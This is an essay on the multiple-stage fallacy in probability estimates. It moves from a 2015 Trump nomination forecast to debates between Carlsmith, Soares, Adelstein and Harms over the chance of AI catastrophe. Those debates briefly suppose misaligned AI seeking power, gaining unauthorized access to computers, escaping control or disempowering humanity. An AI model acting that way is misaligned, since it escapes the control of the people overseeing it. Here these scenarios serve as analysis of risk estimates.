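In August 2015 Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The reference website Arbital's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, and multiplying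 six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

Trump won the nomination. Morris (2016) reports that FiveThirtyEight had compared him to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose campaigns failed, and that Silver still put Trump's chances at 12% or 13% in January 2016. The result alone doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty.

Yudkowsky made a more telling comparison during the primaries, after Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

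This comparison isn't conclusive either. Silver's 25% had to cover every way Trump might have got through four stages, including narrow escapes, whereas the traders knew how many delegates he had and how his rivals were doing. Still, the gap is large, and Silver later admitted that he had "acted like a pundit" and had not built a real statistical model. Wang (2016) agrees with him in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. Silver also came to think he should have started at 10–12%. Six stages with a 69% chance each multiply to about 11%, so fairly small changes to each stage would have brought him into that range.

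Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a misleadingly small number. This can happen because they fail to condition on the earlier stages, avoid high probabilities, or treat optional stages as required. Yudkowsky adds that a skeptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

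### Failing to condition on earlier steps

Under the chain rule, each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, instead of a Trump who had already won early contests. He argues that even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than experiencing one.

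An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if five things all go wrong. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the world is "hard", in which case each of the five has a 90% chance of going wrong, whatever happens with the others. Otherwise the world is "easy", and each has a 30% chance. Overall, each has a 60% chance of going wrong, the average of 90% and 30%. Multiplying the five 60% chances together gives 7.8%.

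The correct calculation works out each world separately:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.295 + 0.001 = 0.296

The answer is 29.6%, almost four times as high. The steps are connected because each failure is evidence that the world is hard, and in a hard world the next thing will probably go wrong too.

| Step | Chance that the world is hard, given that all earlier steps went wrong | Chance that this step also goes wrong | Chance that every step so far goes wrong |
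|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% | 29.6% |

Multiplying the five probabilities in the third column gives the right answer, so the error in the 7.8% comes from the probabilities used to calculate it. If a reader understands the problem but raises each later probability by only half as much as they should, they get 16%.

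Conditioning also reduces the effect of adding steps. A sixth step of the same kind would lower the correct answer by about a tenth, from 29.6% to 26.6%, and the naive answer by four-tenths, from 7.8% to 4.7%.

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism is of Jeff Kaufman's estimate about cryonics, in which Kaufman multiplied about 30 probabilities. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman's figures imply only about a 3% chance of a person getting frozen and staying frozen successfully. If that did happen, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. The commenter doubted that anyone could adjust 30 probabilities for every such possibility.

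#### Does AI risk have a hidden common cause?

Soares thinks something similar applies to the argument for AI catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that the future usually surprises people, so if it passes through the first one or two stages that someone named in advance, some underlying force is probably at work and makes the later stages more likely too.

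Carlsmith, replying in the same document, agreed and suggested what the force might be. AI abilities might grow very fast and be concentrated in very few hands, civilization might be generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky might be right about AI. But Carlsmith saw little connection between some of the steps. For example, how hard alignment turns out to be has little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives or how well society responds to it. The two-worlds example is therefore an extreme case, in which a single unknown fact affects all five steps equally.

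One step can also make a later step less likely. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, governments might be alarmed enough to impose controls they would never have considered otherwise. A reader who forgot this would overestimate the chance of permanent disempowerment.

Soares expects governments to waste any such warning, as he thinks they wasted the lessons of the coronavirus pandemic. He also thinks that few AI systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith finds the pandemic example fairly compelling, but points to the strong public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. To apply the chain rule, both have to judge what would happen after the damage, which the rule itself can't determine.

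### Avoiding high probabilities

People who have read about overconfidence hesitate to say that anything is 95% likely. According to Soares, if they try to look "reasonably uncertain" about every step, their probabilities stay around one-half, so an argument with *n* steps ends up with a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever it is about. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six.

Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two numbers, and Soares worries that this habit produced it. The evidence is mixed. Carlsmith's six probabilities range from 40% to 95%, so he did not just answer "about half" each time. His shorter version, with three premises, also came to about 5%, whereas someone who always answered 50% would get a result eight times as high with three premises as with six. But Carlsmith already knew the result of the longer version when he chose the probabilities for the shorter one.

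Soares also tried both versions. With three premises, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He predicted that using six premises would lower his answer, and it did. He gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. So the effect lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points even though he was on guard against it, but this is a very small part of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

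High probabilities are sometimes correct. To match the markets' 74%, a forecaster would have needed to give about 90% for Trump collecting enough delegates and 80% for the convention. Yudkowsky says both figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone who hadn't seen the market price.

One commenter replied that people are much more often overconfident, because they trust flimsy models. Both can be right about the same forecast. Suppose each of ten steps has a 90% chance, given the earlier ones, and a cautious forecaster says 60% for each. The true probability of the outcome is 35%, but the forecaster gets 0.6%, so caution about every step has made them overconfident that the outcome won't happen.

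Yudkowsky's comparison suggests checking for this problem by stopping partway through the list and asking whether the remaining probability is believable. After the first four of Carlsmith's premises, misaligned AI systems are in use and have done over a trillion dollars of damage. His last two figures, 40% and 95%, leave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, while Soares's leave 95%. A reader can imagine seeing that damage in the news and ask which number seems closer to right. Imagining the damage may change their mind less than the real event would, so if anything they should expect their answer to move further from where it started.

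### Treating optional stages as required

The product of the steps is the probability that all of them happen. If the outcome can also come about without one of them, its total probability is higher:

P(outcome) = P(outcome with every step) + P(outcome with at least one step missing)

Yudkowsky doesn't think this error mattered much in Silver's forecast, but Arbital gives an example of it. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a contested convention, so he never had to get through the sixth. A forecaster could also have handled this by conditioning, since a candidate who already has a majority of the delegates is almost sure to win there.

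Carlsmith's product is a lower bound for the same reason. In his replies to Soares, he says that scenarios in which one of his premises fails probably don't account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI, because almost any story of this kind involves most of the premises. For example, it is hard to describe AI systems taking permanent control of the world without doing a trillion dollars of damage on the way. If scenarios with a failed premise accounted for half of the risk, the total would be double the product, or about 10%.

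Incentives and Alignment Difficulty are the premises that a catastrophe could most easily happen without. For instance, people might fail to align a system even if aligning it would have been fairly easy. A skeptic who mainly doubts those two premises should be careful not to treat those doubts as doubts about the conclusion.

### The case for multiplying anyway

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule of probability is false. He accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares have identified two real errors, conditioning badly on earlier stages and treating optional stages as required. But he thinks many readers remember the fallacy's name and forget the errors, so they object to any argument that multiplies several probabilities.

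Yudkowsky's criticism of Kaufman supports this complaint. He accused Kaufman of conditioning badly and ignoring alternative routes in his cryonics estimate. Kaufman replied that all the probabilities were conditional, though his write-up hadn't made that clear. He said he had left out other routes because the ones people had suggested all seemed much less likely. Kaufman might still have conditioned too weakly, as the commenter argued, but counting the steps isn't enough to show that.

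Kaufman also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and to know whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. That is a fair request, because one election can't show how well the method usually works. Another commenter, who had forecast for a large tournament called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into steps all the time. This is only one person's memory, and it doesn't show that the steps made those forecasters accurate. But it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that the whole method is doomed.

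Forecasters who refuse to split an event into steps may fail to notice how much has to happen. Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning in the middle of a shark attack. Anyone judging that prediction should obviously consider its parts separately. The experiments on conjunctions suggest that people often need to be reminded to do this, even with only two events. A person who follows Yudkowsky's advice and never multiplies has to rely on intuition, which tends to give too high a probability.

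Carlsmith's solution is to find whatever connects the steps and make it a premise. If the main question about Trump in 2015 was whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should first estimate how likely that was, then estimate his chance of winning the nomination if he was and if he wasn't. The two-worlds calculation has the same structure.

Byrnes gives an example of careful conditioning for AI. Suppose a development team has fixed three problems, each after it appeared. This shows that the team is good at repairs, but makes it less likely that they will prevent a fourth problem. If they had prevented the first three, there would be more reason to expect them to prevent the fourth. Someone who writes only "the team handled the earlier problems" leaves out the detail that determines the next probability.

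### Adelstein's 2.6%

Matthew Adelstein, who writes the philosophy blog Bentham's Bulldog, multiplied five probabilities in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and got a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, so his estimate is a good test of both the criticism and the defense. He also thinks 2.6% is a terrible risk and wants the world to do far more about it.

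His argument lists five things that could prevent the disaster. The last column gives the chance that each one fails, assuming all the earlier ones did.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
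| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

The product 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 is 2.6%. Elsewhere in his review, Adelstein describes the chance of a shutdown after a near miss as roughly a coin flip. Using 50% for that step would raise the product to 3.2%.

Adelstein observes that even if each of five safeguards had a 90% chance of failing, the chance of all five failing would be only 59%. A reader objected that any mistakes in the five predictions would be correlated, and asked why Adelstein combined them as though they were independent. Taken literally, this objection is wrong, because the chain rule doesn't assume independence. The 59% is correct if each 90% is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed.

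But the reader has identified a real danger. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, one explanation is that Adelstein is too optimistic about alignment in general, in which case the sophisticated methods will probably fail too. A probability that is properly conditional on the first failure already accounts for this, so what matters is whether his figures are conditional in this way.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose Adelstein's figures for the three middle safeguards (30%, 30% and 40%) were his estimates of the chance that each fails, considered alone. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance that the pessimists are right, in which case each of the three has a 90% chance of failing. His figures then imply that if the pessimists are wrong, the chances of failure are 10%, 10% and about 23%. The chance that all three fail is 18.4%, compared with the 3.6% he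 gets by multiplying. Including the first and last steps, the probability of catastrophe rises from 2.6% to about 13%.

#### Harms's objections

The most detailed reply is *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* by Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works. Harms grants that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that Adelstein avoids the most obvious mistakes, but he thinks Adelstein makes subtler versions of all three errors.

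The best evidence for bad conditioning is in Adelstein's reasons for optimism about sophisticated alignment methods. One is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behavior they want. But this step of the argument assumes ordinary training has already failed, and reinforcement learning is a central part of ordinary training. Harms calls this double counting, which seems right. Other items on Adelstein's list, such as a lie detector for AI, could still work after ordinary training failed.

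Harms asks why the two alignment steps are separate at all. Giving each a 70% chance of success leaves a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that both fail, so the combined step has a 91% chance of success. Combining them doesn't change the product, but a reader may be less willing to say "I am 91% sure that we will solve alignment in time" than to say "70%" twice.

Adelstein also says that many steps of the argument are quite uncertain on an outside view, which judges a claim by how similar claims usually turn out. Harms responds with a parody. Suppose someone divides the next century into years and modestly gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each year, given that it survived the previous ones. Multiplying these hundred probabilities gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The same modesty about each step that lowers Adelstein's estimate of catastrophe would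 make catastrophe likely here, because humanity now has to get through every step to survive.

A similar problem affects anyone who falls back on 50% for each step. That default isn't neutral, because the total depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. With Adelstein's five steps, the total is about 3%, close to his own estimate. Combining the alignment steps first raises it to about 6%. Harms proposes only two steps, that we build superintelligence and that things go badly if we do, which makes the risk 25%.

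Harms objects that some stages are optional and lists several routes to catastrophe that the five steps leave out. People might deliberately use AI to kill, a single rogue system might succeed while most systems are aligned, or humans might gradually lose control by competing with AI. This criticism would be fair if Adelstein treated 2.6% as the whole risk, but he separately puts the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%.

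Harms then splits one of Adelstein's safeguards into steps. For a near miss to save humanity, the AI has to do something scary, and people have to notice, band together to stop it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, far below Adelstein's 60%. That change alone would raise the total from 2.6% to about 4.4%.

This is useful because Adelstein treated a complicated success as a single step. But Harms's 33% is open to the criticism he makes of Adelstein. A world that notices the danger and organizes against it is probably more likely to win and to enforce a ban, so the later figures may need to be higher than 80%.

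Adelstein is also estimating something different from the claim in the book's title, which is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence. Harms argues that a ban that prevents the disaster is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. If we leave out the chance that nobody builds superintelligence and the chance of a shutdown, Adelstein's other three figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. That is still far below what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but nearly three times his headline number.

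### Is the argument a chain at all?

Harms split the near-miss safeguard into parts, which made survival depend on several things going right. Soares does the same with Carlsmith's whole argument. He worries that Carlsmith's 5% depends mostly on whether catastrophe or survival has to meet a list of conditions.

Carlsmith tried to guard against framing effects by restating his argument as a list of ways humanity could survive. Soares replies that this doesn't help, because any one item on the new list is still enough for survival. Someone who gives each of six items about a 50% chance will put the probability of survival at about 63/64. Soares says the real test is to compare a list of everything that must go wrong for catastrophe with a list of everything that must go right for survival.

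Soares supposes that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is good at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. A similarly cautious person going through Carlsmith's list would find catastrophe unlikely. Since the two lists describe the same future, at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

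Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that the result depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions. It might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 40% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, its total chance is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or 53.5%, more than twice Soares's figure. Treating optional stages as required can therefore exaggerate the danger as well as understate it.

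#### Soares's answer to his own objection

In his 2022 post arguing that catastrophe is likely, Soares (So8res) imagines a critic accusing him of the "dual fallacy", since he has warned others against multiplying lists of conditions but now offers a long list of his own. He answers that the conditions are correlated, mainly because they depend on how competent humanity is.

Soares therefore accepts that adding more problems to the list can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence. This is the two-worlds calculation again, with survival as the outcome and competence as the unknown fact.

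The reply answers the charge of bad arithmetic, but it also means that the length of the list adds little to Soares's conclusion, which depends mainly on a pessimistic judgment about institutions. He supports that judgment mostly with the US government's response to the coronavirus. A skeptic who expects governments and companies to behave better when the danger is obvious doesn't need to challenge the items one by one.

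#### Winning positions

The forecaster Eli Lifland, in a review of Carlsmith's report, compares the problem to a strategy board game. Good players plan how to reach a position from which they will probably win, not just how to avoid the next loss. For AI, that would be a position in which nobody is going to release systems that could disempower humanity. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether one particular system will cause a disaster and to forget how many developers there could be.

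Suppose there are 20 developers, and each has a 95% chance of never releasing a dangerous system. A reader thinking about a typical developer sees a 5% risk. If the developers are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid releasing one is only 36%. In practice, developers copy each other's methods and face many of the same laws, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all succeed would be higher than 36%.

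Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether humanity can reach a state in which no one releases such systems. But he objected to asking the broader question of whether humanity reaches the best possible future, because that would bring in deliberate misuse and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that even someone who only wants to avoid an obvious catastrophe needs to know which situations would be stable.

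Despite these doubts, Lifland also gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises: 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%. Their product is 30%, six times Carlsmith's original estimate. The format may pull estimates down, but people who use it can still disagree about the world.

#### Adding up overlapping routes

People who see catastrophe as having many possible causes can make the opposite mistake. Suppose someone lists six ways that AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance. Adding the chances gives 60%, which is correct only if no two could happen together. If the six are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 47%.

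The overlap could be much greater. If all six routes require that developers first lose control of a powerful AI system, and the chance of that is 12%, then the total chance of catastrophe from these routes can't exceed 12%, however many such routes anyone adds. A person who lists an engineered virus, a cyberattack and a robot army may be describing three things the same escaped system could do, and most of the uncertainty is about whether it escapes.

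This mistake can be hard to spot because people often don't give numbers. They call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive" and leave the listener with the impression that catastrophe must be likely. A list of routes to catastrophe supports that impression only if at least one route is fairly probable, or if many routes have substantial probabilities and don't all depend on the same unlikely condition.

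### Dwindling probabilities in the philosophy of religion

Philosophers had a similar dispute about historical arguments for Christianity. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga considered an argument that starts with the existence of God and moves through God's wish to reveal something to humanity, and the teachings and resurrection of Jesus, to the truth of Christian doctrine. He gave each step a probability he considered generous, conditional on the earlier steps, and found that the product was too low to justify firm belief. He called this the principle of dwindling probabilities. Plantinga, a Christian himself, was arguing that faith doesn't need to rest on an argument of this kind.

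Timothy McGrew replied in *Has Plantinga Refuted the Historical Argument?* (2004) that the probabilities need not dwindle in this way, because evidence for a later step can also support an earlier one. Any good evidence that God raised Jesus from the dead would also be evidence that God exists. Someone who keeps the probability of God's existence fixed while examining the historical evidence ignores that evidence's bearing on whether God exists.

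For a less contentious example, suppose a farmer thinks there is a 30% chance that a fox lives nearby, and a 10% chance that such a fox would raid the henhouse tonight, so the chance of a raid is 3%. In the morning, the farmer finds paw prints by the henhouse door. The chance of finding such prints is 90% after a raid and 1% otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance that there was a raid is now 74%.

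The prints also raise the probability that a fox lives nearby from 30% to 81%. If there is a fox, the probability that it raided the henhouse is now 91%. Multiplying 0.81 by 0.91 gives the correct answer, 74%. A farmer who updated only the second step would multiply 0.30 by 0.91 and get 27%.

People can easily make this mistake with Carlsmith's premises because they consider them in order. Suppose researchers found that advanced AI systems often tried to gain unauthorized access to other computers. Most readers would see this as evidence for Power-Seeking, but it would also support Alignment Difficulty, because it would suggest that such behavior is hard to train away. Evidence that very capable systems reliably stayed within their limits should lower the probability of both premises. A reader who updates only one premise will change their estimate of the conclusion too little in either case.

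#### Chains and cables

In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that philosophers should trust a large and varied set of arguments more than any single proof. He said their reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibers can be very slender as long as there are enough of them and they are closely connected, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link.

A chain consists of claims that must all be true, while the fibers of a cable are separate reasons to believe the same claim. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance, then learns of three independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, which is a probability of 75%. Any one of the pieces alone would have raised it only to 25%.

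Some defenders of the argument for AI catastrophe treat it as a collection of reasons, so that a flaw in one need not be fatal. They cite the difficulty of specifying goals, the usefulness of power, the pressure of competition and the worries of many experts. They are right if these are all reasons to believe the same premise. But if nobody builds AI systems capable of taking over, there will be no takeover, however strong the reasons to think such systems would be hard to align.

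The fibers also have to be independent. If the three pieces of evidence above all come from the same experiment, and any one of them would guarantee the other two, they count as one piece and the probability is 25%, not 75%. Similarly, if ten experts all found the same book convincing, their worries may be little stronger as evidence than one expert's.

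## Distrust of long persuasive arguments in general

Some skeptics can't find a weak step in the argument for AI catastrophe, see nothing wrong with the arithmetic, and still decline the conclusion. They distrust this whole kind of argument. That can look like stubbornness, but there is a reasonable case for it:

1. Clever people have produced many convincing arguments for false conclusions.
2. A reader who meets one in an unfamiliar field often can't find the flaw.
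3. So the reader would be convinced almost as often by a bad argument as by a good one.
4. Being convinced is therefore weak evidence, and the reader should stay close to what they believed before.

Suppose that one in ten arguments for startling conclusions in some field is correct, and that a reader finds 90% of the correct ones convincing. If the reader also finds 60% of the incorrect ones convincing, an argument that convinces them has about a 14% chance of being correct, barely above the initial 10%. If they find only 10% of the incorrect ones convincing, the chance is 50%. The case for distrusting persuasive arguments therefore depends mostly on the premise that incorrect arguments often convince readers, which is truer of some readers and fields than of others.

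### Learned helplessness about arguments

In psychology, learned helplessness means giving up on escape after repeated failures. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to judging arguments in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and thought the same of them, and then of the rebuttals to the rebuttals.

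Reading other cranks changed Alexander's mind. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but they contradicted one another. For example, Noah's flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

In a later repost of the essay, he says he trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should be warier, because otherwise any dishonest politician or businessman could talk them into anything. But he is glad that some people never become helpless, since only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. What seems too weird to consider also depends on one's surroundings, since in some circles it is weird to say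 that astrology doesn't work.

A reader who gives up on judging arguments about AI can't defer to experts as they could to the archaeology professors, because AI experts' guesses at the chance of catastrophe range from 0% to almost 100%. Experts can also agree and be wrong. A law student who commented on the repost had researched the history of eugenics and found that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. Pierce Butler was the only justice who dissented when the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, and he gave no reasons. In that case, a general distrust of clever arguments would have protected people from an error that deferring to experts would have led them into.

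Alexander doesn't consider himself helpless to judge arguments about AI. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to an AI optimist, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 33%.

### Reasoning that could justify anything

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focuses more on styles of argument than on the reader's abilities. His 2025 essay discusses what he calls *Galaxy Brain Resistance*, from "galaxy-brained", internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it reaches an absurd conclusion. A style of reasoning has low resistance if people can easily use it to justify something they had already decided for other reasons. Buterin compares this to falsifiability in science, since arguments that can justify any conclusion don't support one over another.

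Some reasoning about AI fits this description. Someone might say that humanity's whole future is at stake, so even a tiny reduction in risk is worth almost any sacrifice. That could justify banning AI, but it could equally justify racing to build it before a less careful rival does. Carlsmith's six premises are less flexible, because each could turn out to be false and evidence can count against most of them.

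Buterin recommends having firm principles that override slick reasoning, and avoiding incentives that distort one's thinking. Firm principles mostly protect people from doing something terrible, and don't settle what they should believe. A person who has resolved never to use violence can still put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% or 90%. The advice about incentives is more relevant to estimating that risk, and it applies to both sides. Employees of AI companies stand to gain if people think the risk is low, while someone who has spent a career warning about AI would find it hard to admit the danger was small.

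### Doubting one's own reasoning

Philosophers have long worried about how much to trust their own reasoning. David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), points out that the rules of mathematics are certain but people make mistakes applying them. A mathematician who has just found a proof should be cautious about it, and becomes more confident with each rereading and with the approval of other mathematicians. When accounts are long, merchants lay them out in a way that makes them more reliable than the bookkeeper's skill alone would.

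Philosophers call evidence about how well someone has reasoned "higher-order evidence." In a 2010 paper with that title, David Christensen imagines a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and then learns of their own 36 hours without sleep. The patient's symptoms have not changed, but the resident should be less sure of the diagnosis, because tired doctors make mistakes without noticing.

Joshua Schechter argued in 2013 that a long enough series of deductions can leave someone without good reason to believe the conclusion, even if they made no mistakes, because they should suspect that they made one. If a person gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance of getting all 50 steps of an argument right is about 61%.

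This doubt is separate from any doubt about the premises. In an argument with only six premises, a slip in the logic is a fairly minor worry. More likely, the reader has misjudged a premise or the list leaves out something important, and rereading may not reveal either mistake.

#### Does the doubt ever stop?

Hume argued that when we correct a belief for our own fallibility, the correction is itself a fallible judgment, so it needs correcting too, and so does the next one. He thought each correction would weaken the original belief further, until nothing was left of it. If he is right, someone who starts doubting their own reasoning has no good place to stop and will lose confidence in everything, including the claim that AI is safe.

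However, endless reductions don't have to bring confidence to zero if they get smaller. If the first correction takes away 10% of someone's confidence, the second 1% of what remains, the third 0.1%, and so on forever, they keep 89% of it. A second look might also show that they are more reliable than they thought. And any probability taken from "AI will cause a catastrophe" has to go to "it won't", so doubt can't reduce both to zero. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a paper on how philosophers have treated Hume's argument, David Stove called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius."

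So the regress is not a good objection to the modest claim that people should allow for their own mistakes. Hume didn't expect the regress to persuade anyone. He observed that a person can find no error in the argument and still go on believing things as before. He thought this was because abstract arguments take so much effort to follow that they produce little conviction, even when the same kind of argument would be convincing in history or politics.

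This may describe how many people feel after reading a long argument about AI. But it doesn't show that they are right to be unmoved, since a correct argument on a difficult subject would leave them feeling the same way.

### How far distrust lowers the estimate

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including this kind of doubt in a probability. When an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result is really the chance of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The overall probability of the disaster, X, is

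P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is not) × P(not sound)

Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of existential catastrophe. A reader thinks the argument has only a 20% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it isn't. The overall probability is

0.50 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.108

The reader is fairly sure that the argument is wrong but still puts the chance of catastrophe at 10.8%. Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is right. Lowering the 1% chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong to zero would therefore only reduce the total to 10%, while distrusting the argument more has a larger effect.

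| Chance that the argument is sound | Overall probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25.5% |
| 20% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% |

To get the total below 0.1%, the reader would have to give the argument less than a 0.2% chance of being sound. A reader who can't tell good arguments from bad ones would find that hard to defend, because they also can't be sure that this one is bad. They would need other evidence that such arguments are almost never right.

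#### The skeptic's reply

A skeptic can object to the 20%. Suppose the reader also put the risk at 1% before hearing the argument. Moving from 1% to 10.8% means treating the argument as about 12 times as likely to come up if a catastrophe is on the way as if it isn't. A reader who thinks clever people could produce a convincing argument either way should not move that far. If the reader thinks the argument is only twice as likely to come up when a catastrophe is on the way, their estimate should rise to about 2%.

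This reply is consistent and probably the best version of the skeptic's position. But its conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1% the reader started with, and that number has to come from something other than distrust of arguments. Someone who started at 10% and distrusted the argument just as much would end up at about 18%.

#### Arguments that the risk is tiny

Ord and colleagues developed the formula for reassuring calculations, such as those showing that particle accelerators are safe. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

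A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. A study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results.

A confident skeptic about AI risk has the same problem. Say someone has an argument that the risk is 0.01%, is 90% sure the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 5% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be about 0.5%, which is 50 times the argument's figure. Distrust also lowers estimates close to 100%, so it is a reason for the most confident people on both sides to be less sure.

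#### Finding the possible flaw

According to Ord and colleagues, an argument may fail because its background theory is inadequate, its model applies the theory badly, or its calculations contain a mistake. Carlsmith's calculation is one line and easy to check. It is much harder to know whether the theory that power is useful for almost any goal helps much to predict how real AI systems will behave, or whether six premises are a good model of the future. Asking which of these is likely to be wrong gives a skeptic something to investigate, which a general distrust of long arguments doesn't.

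A second, independent argument can also help. If each argument has an 80% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 64%. The gain is smaller if they share an assumption, as many arguments about AI do.

### Failed predictions of doom

Many skeptics defend a low starting probability by pointing out that people have often predicted disaster and been wrong. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but this did not happen.

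This kind of record is a good reason to distrust arguments for catastrophe. If one in 20 had turned out to be right, a reader might give the next one a 5% chance of being sound, which would make the overall probability 3.5% in the example above. The record is less informative about extinction, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction. What people predicted also matters. If someone warns that the ice on a lake will give way at some point in spring, a safe crossing in February doesn't prove them wrong.

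Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that the past is a poor guide to a technology that advances exponentially and unpredictably. That may be true, but it would also weaken any argument for catastrophe that relies on history. Their survey classifies skeptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so it isn't a good place to look for the best ones.

One objection is that AI becomes an existential risk only if a long series of "if-then" conditions all hold. Some people reject this objection because AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. But harm from today's systems doesn't show that every condition for a permanent loss of control will be met. A better reply would be to describe other routes to catastrophe, or to argue that the conditions are likely to hold.

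### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, published in The Free Press, the economist Tyler Cowen says it distresses him to read about people "arguing" themselves into worrying about existential risk from AI. He thinks nobody can foresee what AI will lead to, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. He is especially wary of a nine-part argument built on concepts that first appeared on an internet forum years ago. He advises people to "take the plunge" and go ahead with AI.

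Cowen also suggests that such arguments tend to be pessimistic because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society will hold together. As a result, the future looks worse the longer people reason about it. This fits the finding that people become more confident in an outcome after explaining how it could happen. If Cowen is right, pessimists' estimates are probably too high, not just uncertain. But his argument doesn't show by how much, and explaining a good outcome also makes people more confident in it.

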